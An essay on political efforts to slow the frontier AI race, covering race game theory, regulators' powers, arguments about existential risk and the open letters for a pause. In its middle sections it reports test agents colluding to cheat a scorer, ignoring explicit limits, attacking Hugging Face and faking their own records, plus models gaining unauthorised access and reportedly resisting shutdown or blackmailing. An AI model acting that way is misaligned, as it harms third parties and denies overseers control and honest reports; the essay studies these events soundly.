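# Political mobilisation to restrain the AI race, and the objections to it

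## Why AI developers race, and who has the power to slow them

The AI race is the competition between companies, and between states, to build more capable artificial intelligence first. Each competitor fears falling behind if it slows down alone. The race centres on frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the companies that train them. Since 2023, campaigners, scientists, legislators and a growing number of the companies' own employees have tried to use political power to slow or stop the race. They fear that developers will lose control of systems nobody fully understands. Their opponents reply that restraint would sacrifice large benefits, or would only let somebody less careful take the lead.

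### The competitors

The American side consists mainly of five companies: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google (including its DeepMind laboratory), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (also known as SpaceXAI). China has more competitors, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, Tencent and Xiaomi. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* reported that the American companies produced ten to twelve new models and variants in September 2026, and cited a Nikkei count of 16 models from ten Chinese companies. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI endorsed his call.

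The scarcest input to AI development is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient of frontier models. Late in 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China, which it equated to a lead of one to two years. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates a smaller gap between the models themselves, of six to seven months.

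Nearly everyone in the race gives competition as the reason for not slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies in July, says that no company or country feels free to slow down alone. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* quotes Shantanu Jain, a signatory from OpenAI, as writing that corporations and countries each gain by accelerating as hard as they can, even if humanity would gain from a slower arrival. Financial interests add to the pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

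Governments reason in much the same way. President Donald Trump rejects a slowdown, arguing that the United States must stay ahead of China; *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto). It is less clear that Beijing is pursuing the same goal as Washington. *Is China winning the AI race?* (The Week, 2025) reported the view that Chinese developers care more about putting AI to work in factories and consumer products than about surpassing human intelligence.

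People who want to restrain AI development propose different measures. A pause halts the training of systems above some level of capability or compute, either for a set time or until conditions are met. A unilateral pause binds one company or country while its rivals carry on. A conditional pause is a promise to stop if the other main developers stop too, and it was the only demand of Stop the AI Race, a group whose San Francisco protest SFist reported. Pacing means deliberately setting the speed of development, which may slow it without stopping it. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he does not mean a halt to training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. A moratorium is a legal ban on some activity until a date or a condition is met, and in AI politics the activity may be training models, building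 data centres or passing state laws.

### A game between two developers

A small game shows why competitors who all fear the outcome may race anyway. Two developers each choose once whether to go slowly or race, without seeing the other's choice. They split a prize worth 100 equally if they make the same choice, while a lone racer takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if both go slowly, 20% if one races and 30% if both race. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each developer also loses a further amount, L. These numbers are illustrative.

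Each developer's expected payoff is its share of the prize times the chance of no catastrophe, minus L times the chance of a catastrophe. A lone racer, for instance, expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2L.

| Outcome for one developer | Expected payoff | L = 100 | L = 300 | L = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 47.5 − 0.05L | 42.5 | 32.5 | 27.5 |
| It races, the rival slows | 80 − 0.2L | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| It slows, the rival races | −0.2L | −20 | −60 | −80 |
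| Both race | 35 − 0.3L | 5 | −55 | −85 |

If a developer expects its rival to slow, racing adds 32.5 to its expected prize and 0.15L to its expected loss, so racing is the better choice when L is below 32.5 ÷ 0.15, or about 217. If it expects the rival to race, racing too adds 35 to its expected prize and 0.1L to its expected loss, so racing is the better choice when L is below 350.

So when L is below 217, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race, and both end up worse off than if both had slowed. At L = 100, each gets 5 instead of 42.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to slow does not solve it, because each side still gains by breaking the promise.

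When L is between 217 and 350, a developer's best reply is to copy its rival. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each developer will slow if it is confident enough that the other will too. The confidence required falls as L rises. At L = 250, a developer should slow only if it puts the chance that its rival will slow above 67%, while at L = 300 the threshold is 29%. In this range, a conditional pause could hold if each developer can check on the other.

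Above 350, a developer does better by slowing, whatever its rival does. If it slows alone, it still does very badly, because the rival's recklessness endangers both, but racing too would be worse.

The result depends heavily on whose losses L includes. A company that cares only about profit can lose little more than its own value, which suggests a low L, while a government that counts its citizens' lives should have a very high one. The probabilities matter just as much. If one racer raised the chance of catastrophe only from 5% to 6%, and two racers raised it to 7%, both thresholds would jump to 4,650 and the middle regime would vanish. Someone who thinks the danger is slight therefore faces a different game from someone who thinks it is grave, even if the prize is the same.

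Researchers disagree about which regime describes the real race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, each of which values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone therefore loses security immediately, while the harm from unsafe AI comes later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that advocates of racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) see the situation this way, but argues that they overestimate the payoff from winning and that their own racing makes the opponent more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports a similar argument from Katzke and Futerman, who call the race a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game, because it raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control for both sides. That reading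 offers more hope, but it requires states to take full account of those risks, and public statements from Washington do not suggest that they do.

### What the simple game leaves out

Real developers choose repeatedly, watch each other, and start from unequal positions, and safety research advances while they wait. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build several of these features into a model of two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily, and once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds it, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The equilibria again depend on the level of risk. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium but pacing, meaning lasting joint restraint, is not; at intermediate risk, both are; at high risk, only pacing is, of the two. Faster safety progress favours pacing. Fudenberg and Koh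 assume that firms consider only their own lost profits, and note that firms which also considered wider social losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

Inequality between developers probably makes the race worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests that a frontrunner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind acted less safely. Under the experiment's payoffs, two players who are always reckless earn more than two who are always careful, until the accumulated chance of ruin passes about 13%.

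*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the formal precursor to these models, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins, and the less safety it kept, the likelier a disaster. In equilibrium, extra teams generally raise the danger. If skill and risk-taking are equally important, teams regard a rival's victory as no better than disaster, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters enough. Additional teams then lower the danger, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

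They also found, more surprisingly, that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. If the two teams in the example could see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind gives up safety to stay in front.

Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' apparently opposite result. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close only frightens them, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's model has firms that keep choosing. Each firm can therefore respond if its rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response holds both back. Since real companies release AI models every few weeks, Fudenberg and Koh's model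 seems the better guide on this point, and it supports the campaigners' demand for outside inspection.

### Who holds a brake

Outsiders can also change the payoffs. In the game with L = 100, a penalty above 25 on any developer that races would make slowing the better choice whatever the rival did. A penalty between 17.5 and 25 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Several kinds of institution could use their powers to change payoffs in this way, or to take the choice away from developers.

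| Holder | Power | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| National legislatures and governments | Statutes, licences, restrictions on access | Training and release of models |
| State legislatures | Safety and disclosure laws | What developers must test and publish |
| European Commission | Information requests, evaluations, fines, withdrawal | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| Planning and grid authorities | Building permits, electricity connections | Data centres, and so future compute |
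| Chip-exporting states | Export licences | Compute in other countries |
| Courts | Damages, injunctions, competition rulings | The cost of causing harm; deals between companies |
| Company boards | Halting a training run or a launch | The company's own models |
| Staff | Refusal, resignation, public warning | Skilled labour and reputation |
| Investors | Withholding capital, shareholder votes | Money for the next model |

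The US government has already intervened once to restrict leading AI models. In the summer of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. So a government can stop a leading product at short notice. However, both measures restricted access to finished models, which is different from slowing work on their successors.

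The European Commission has more detailed powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has enforced the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, against providers of general-purpose models. The office can demand technical documents, run evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, including loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. The Commission may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). Companies could probably tolerate a fine of 3% of turnover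 given how much they expect to gain from AI, but losing the European market would hurt them much more.

So far the Commission has used its powers to request information. The AI Office sent its first binding requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The EU also faces diplomatic pressure. Trump threatened it with "a very big price" after it announced a fine on Google under a different law, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

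American legislatures have mostly required disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require frontier developers to test their models and publish the results along with a safety framework. In his November essay, Amodei asks for federal legislation that would go further and include speed limits on AI that builds its own successors.

Courts can help slow the race or make it harder to slow. Liability for damage raises L for the company that caused it, and thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes a passage in which Amodei says he wants existing liability law to stay in force alongside any new statute. But Amodei's September essay warns that some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and need government support. Critics already call the chief executives' informal agreement a cartel, according to International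 Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Competition law can thus obstruct the agreement that would get two developers out of the dilemma.

Boards could act fastest because they need nobody's permission to stop a training run, but they can also reverse their own commitments. SFist quotes the San Francisco protesters' complaint that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Staff have less power, but they can draw public attention. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September before his stock options vested, his warnings drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Investors have so far mostly funded the race. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports the calls for restraint alongside xAI's $20 billion funding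 round and Anthropic's confidential draft filing for a share offering.

Mobilisation is the effort to get those who have the power to slow AI developers to use it. It can involve votes, campaign money, petitions, lawsuits, street protests or resignations, and most of the people who take part don't have that power themselves. Whether they are right to try depends first on how large the danger is.

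## Does advanced AI endanger civilisation?

Most of the people who want to restrain AI fear a civilisational-scale risk, meaning a chance that AI causes human extinction or that humanity permanently loses the ability to govern itself. AI may also bring fraud, unemployment and surveillance, which can justify regulation, but few people would halt the whole field because of them. The argument for the larger danger has four premises:

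1. AI systems may come to exceed people at most tasks, including research, persuasion and planning.
2. Developers cannot yet reliably set such systems' goals, or check what those goals are.
3. A system with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction, and its abilities would give it the means.
4. Competition shortens the time for checking, so somebody may build such a system before anyone knows how to make it safe.

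If all four premises hold, people could permanently lose control of systems more capable than they are. People who accept all four still disagree widely about how likely that is.

### A sudden loss of control, and a gradual one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect superintelligence (here, AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks) to kill everyone if anybody builds it with anything like current methods.

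Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the danger comes from how AI models are made. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing its goals directly, and then find out how it behaves. Many different goals could produce the same high-scoring behaviour in training but different behaviour later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproducing, yet humans invented contraception. A system could endanger people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off, which would make people an obstacle. Engineers would have to succeed at the first real attempt, because they could not learn from a failure that killed them.

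*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* overstates the certainty of its conclusion. Training could plausibly produce unintended goals, but the book's argument depends on nearly all of those goals being lethal when a very capable system pursues them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people flourish in only a tiny fraction of the outcomes a system might prefer, and that no current method can precisely instil a preference for those outcomes. Critics can answer that training does not pick goals at random. Models learn from human writing and developers correct them repeatedly, so a small error might leave a system flawed but not lethal. Nobody can test either claim on a system that does not exist yet. I therefore think the book gives good reason to worry about superintelligence, but little reason to be sure of the result.

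*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how AI could endanger civilisation without a sudden leap in capability or a hostile machine. Economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles more cheaply, strikes and votes have less influence, and any firm or government that keeps people in charge for their own sake falls behind those that do not. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which AI displaces workers until they can no longer afford what they need to survive.

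*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts in which people gradually lose power assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Data centres depend on power stations, chip factories and public order, and a population that was losing its livelihood would probably disrupt all three. Defenders of these accounts can reply that by then AI might both run production and protect it. The speed of the loss matters a great deal for politics. If it is gradual, people keep real power for years and could use it to change course, whereas if it is sudden, they may have no warning that they recognise.

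### Whether AI will outrun people, and how soon

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, disputes the first premise as it applies to language models. He argues that a system trained to predict text has no adequate model of the physical world and cannot plan as animals do, so making it larger will not produce human-level intelligence. But he does not deny that machines could reach that level, and his company is trying a different method. If he is right, the world has more time to deal with the danger, which still remains. His description also fits today's systems less well than those of 2023, because developers now train them to complete long tasks as well as to predict text.

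The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader challenge in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is now, but they compare it to electricity and the internet, and expect people and organisations to stay in control of it.

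Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between new AI methods, products built on those methods, and people's adoption of the products, which advance at different speeds. Methods have improved quickly, but adoption has been slower, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. Caution is often warranted. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Factories took nearly 40 years after the first central power station to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

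This is a strong argument against forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, even though the figures on use are now two years old. It is a weaker argument against a loss of control, which requires only that a few developers give very capable systems access to their own computers. Those developers adopt AI faster than anyone else, and a loss of control could happen even if hospitals and factories adopted none. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

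### Ordinary means of control

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) counters that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, and that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. An AI cannot get money, machinery or legal permission by redesigning itself. Narayanan and Kapoor favour familiar remedies, including auditing, fail-safes and circuit breakers. After automated trading apparently contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, for example, regulators introduced rules to interrupt runaway trading.

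That example also shows where the two sides disagree. The market survived the crash, so regulators could learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to fail in the same way, with many small accidents that teach institutions how to prevent large ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system that predicts it would lose to behave well until it is strong enough to win, so that small accidents teach little about the large one. This seems to me the crux of the dispute, more than any forecast of how quickly AI will improve.

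Developers have become less confident that they can check their models. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that as its models get better at evading safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, its ability to measure how well their aims match its own "may decline as a result". According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also says that models could resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that AI models, including Anthropic's, have already shown behaviour resembling blackmail.

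Sceptics doubt that such behaviour could defeat a company that controls the hardware. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that "we are very far away" from such a disaster and that he worries far more about an escaped virus. But Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet.

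The filing supports the fourth premise, on competition, because Anthropic admits that it may develop models too quickly to evaluate and safeguard them properly. Critics can object that a firm whose product causes a disaster will suffer for it, which should make competitors careful. But Mint also quotes Anthropic's concern that an accident with any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry. If careful firms bear part of the damage from a careless rival's accident, the market gives firms too little incentive to be careful.

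### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on how capable agents behave when nobody is watching closely comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents (AI systems that act through computer tools) on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, each agent must break into a piece of test software through one specified weakness. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break into that way. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data.

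At OpenAI's invitation, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company investigating. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack grew out of a joint effort to cheat the program that scored the test, and that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. Their instructions told them to use only the specified weakness. Some recognised that the attack lay outside their task and joined it anyway. The agents also divided the work, with one sending hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group.

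In more than 7% of the transcripts, the agents also experimented on a small scale with faking parts of their own records. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they seldom seemed to want to deceive people. One of the worst cases he found was an agent that submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

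METR's investigation has serious limits, most of which METR lists itself. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity and an unreleased research model for the rest. METR says that its AI readers made many errors, sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view, and could have deliberately misled it without its noticing. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, although METR found no important removals beyond those it marks. METR took no fee, but it used free access to OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that some decisions about the text were influenced by wanting companies to keep inviting investigators. It did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how the agents went on to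 compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also did not establish which parts of the agents' training caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR wants outsiders to answer after such incidents.

Even so, hundreds of agents in this incident together exceeded their authority and harmed a third party. They pursued the goal their developers had given them but disregarded the explicit limits that came with it. This supports the second premise. It also gives some support to the third, because evading oversight was useful even for a goal as ordinary as passing a test.

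The Hugging Face incident does not show that the agents could end civilisation, or that they had any tendency to try. They were trying to improve a test score, and nobody has found that they sought lasting power. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), states that the company had weakened the usual protections for the evaluation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and a rogue AI that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. Nobody knows whether the agents would have tricked Hugging Face's staff, or resisted being turned off, if that had helped their scores. The same article raises this question, and the answer would matter more than anything METR measured.

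Anthropic has had similar trouble. Mills reports that four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one used a password it had found to gain administrator access and view someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is reassuring about the models' goals, but less so about what they will do to complete an assigned task.

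Experts interpret the July attack very differently. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot and perhaps the last. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" from science fiction, about as worrying as an alien landing. I think this comparison fails because AI has already broken into a company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, took a middle position five months before the attack. It judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, and that models had become better at telling tests from real use.

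The attack also poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never released, and they did their damage during a test, before any deployment in the usual sense. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that giving an agent tools and a network connection is a deployment, and that better isolation is ordinary security work. But a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered the incident.

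### What researchers and companies believe

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from 2023. AI Impacts, a research group, received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. About 15% of those it contacted took part. AI Impacts asked about extinction in four ways, mostly to different groups.

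| What respondents gave a probability for | Median |
|---|---|
| The long-run effect of human-level AI being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
| AI causing extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| The same outcome because people cannot control AI | 10% |

DailyAI reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability of at least 10%. So serious concern is common among people who build AI, and campaigners did not invent it.

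The numbers deserve little trust. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the median answer to the last question should be no higher than the median for the second, yet it is twice as high. The survey's forecasts of timing are even stranger. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same odds that machines could do every occupation only by 2116. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that answers are sensitive to framing, which is why the survey asks about the same topic in several ways. The low response rate could bias the results in either direction. It would have raised the estimates if worried researchers were keener to answer, or if people who thought the questions silly ignored them. Researchers who are good at training models are also not necessarily good at forecasting their effects on the world.

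People closer to the frontier tend to give higher figures. Amodei puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade. Among 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields who answered a survey in February 2026, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. These people know the technology well, but many of them chose their work because they already thought AI was dangerous. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that its warnings flatter the companies by implying that they are building something immensely powerful.

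Anthropic's share prospectus partly tests that suspicion, because companies can be sued over what they tell investors. The State of AI makes this point, noting that Anthropic's earlier warnings about extinction had done the company little harm and helped its brand. The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse or weaponise advanced AI, or if it replicates or operates with too much autonomy. But lawyers also have a reason to list every conceivable danger, since a company is safer from lawsuits over risks that it disclosed. The warning therefore shows that Anthropic's management thought the risk worth disclosing, but not how likely they think it is.

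Demand for Anthropic's shares does not settle whether advanced AI endangers civilisation, because an investor who expects extinction gains nothing by holding cash instead. Investors bought $81.3 billion of the shares in November and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

### How high the probability has to be

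Some critics reject all such numbers. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events or a tested theory, and that extinction by AI has neither, which leaves only personal judgement. Dan Williams, a philosopher who thinks AI probably won't kill us, told Mounk in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us* that the uncertainty is enormous at almost every level.

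Estimates vary so much because modest differences of judgement about each step towards catastrophe compound. Suppose that catastrophe requires four steps, and that a person gives each the same probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. At 90% for each step, the total probability is about 66%. At 50% it is about 6%, and at 30% it is below 1%. This method leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as gradual disempowerment, so the true total could be higher.

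I think the objection is right about precision, but governments still have to decide, because doing nothing is also a bet on how large the risk is. They can work out how high the probability of catastrophe would have to be for a given measure to be worthwhile, then ask whether it might plausibly be that high. A measure breaks even when its cost equals the probability of catastrophe times the share of that risk it removes times the loss. For illustration, if each life is valued at $1 million, the loss of eight billion lives comes to $8,000 trillion.

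| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing and incident reports | $10 billion | 1% | 0.0125% |
| Slowdown by all the main developers | $10 trillion | 20% | 0.625% |
| Slowdown by one country alone | $10 trillion | 1% | 12.5% |

Counting future generations would lower these thresholds, while counting the people who would die waiting for medicines that AI might have brought, as opponents of a pause do, would raise them. If a slowdown by one country handed the lead to a more careless rival, it would increase the risk, so no probability would be high enough to justify the slowdown.

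Political action can be justified even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong. Testing and outside inspection are justified if the chance of catastrophe is at least about 1 in 8,000, and after the events of July I find it hard to defend a lower estimate. A joint slowdown requires a higher probability, though still somewhat below 1%. The evidence permits an estimate that high but does not prove it, and a government that acts on it must accept that it may be giving up large benefits for nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and they would rather reduce the uncertainty and make society more resilient. Their warning is strongest against a unilateral pause, which requires both a high probability of catastrophe and a good reason to think that rivals would not carry on.

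## The open letters for a pause, and what delay would cost

Campaigners first asked for a halt to frontier AI in open letters. Signing a letter takes little effort and obliges nobody to act, so the organisers have to hope that governments and companies notice who signed. Between March 2023 and October 2025, both the signatories and the demand changed a great deal.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

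OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest language model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered all the main developers. If the companies did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, while the public enjoyed what the institute called a long "AI summer" with existing systems. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, signed alongside Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 31,000 people joined them, although anybody could sign, and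 the institute had to remove some false names in the first days.

No company paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk announced xAI in July.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. They could all sign because the statement committed them to nothing specific. It probably still had some effect. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded to it publicly, and in November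 he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm. But Sunak was already meeting the companies when the statement appeared, so nobody can say how much it contributed.

The Future of Life Institute returned on 22 October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence, a call for a prohibition on development that Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the same day. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and also "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports both conditions, along with a poll in which the American public broadly agreed with them. (The institute gives money to Transformer's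 publisher.)

The Statement's signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, and counted more than 50,000 of them. The Future of Life Institute later reported almost 65,000, including eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed the earlier statement of May 2023, did not sign this one.

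| Text | Demand | Signatories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | Mainly researchers and technology executives | No laboratory paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Researchers and the heads of leading laboratories | Governments discussed the risk openly, without binding limits |
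| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Researchers, politicians of left and right, retired officials, clergy, celebrities | No government has enacted the ban |

Broadening the campaign in 2025 made its demand less precise. A laboratory could have violated the institute's March 2023 demand by starting a particular training run, even though nobody had agreed on how to measure "more powerful". The Statement does not specify the capability at which development becomes forbidden, who judges the scientific consensus, or what counts as strong support. Bannon and Rice might well disagree about all three, and one of them would probably not have signed a text that settled these points.

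The Statement's first condition could also make the ban permanent, because scientists may need to examine a superintelligent system before they can agree that it is safe. Defenders of the Statement can reply that drug makers, too, have to show that a new drug is safe. But a drug company may make its drug and try it on a few people first, whereas the Statement forbids development itself.

ControlAI, a British campaign group, lobbies legislators directly. Its statement says that specialised AI helps science, medicine and public services but that superintelligence would endanger national security. It asks the government to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems, as the Labour party promised in its 2024 manifesto. ControlAI's staff brief parliamentarians individually and then ask them to sign. They briefed more than 70 between late 2024 and May 2025, including members of the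 devolved legislatures, and by December 2025 more than 100 had signed, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. Regulation is a smaller demand than prohibition, but an official could start drafting a bill from it. However, British ministers control most of Parliament's timetable, so backbenchers and peers can embarrass them but cannot force them to introduce a bill, and they had not introduced one by the end of 2025.

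### The complaint about present harms

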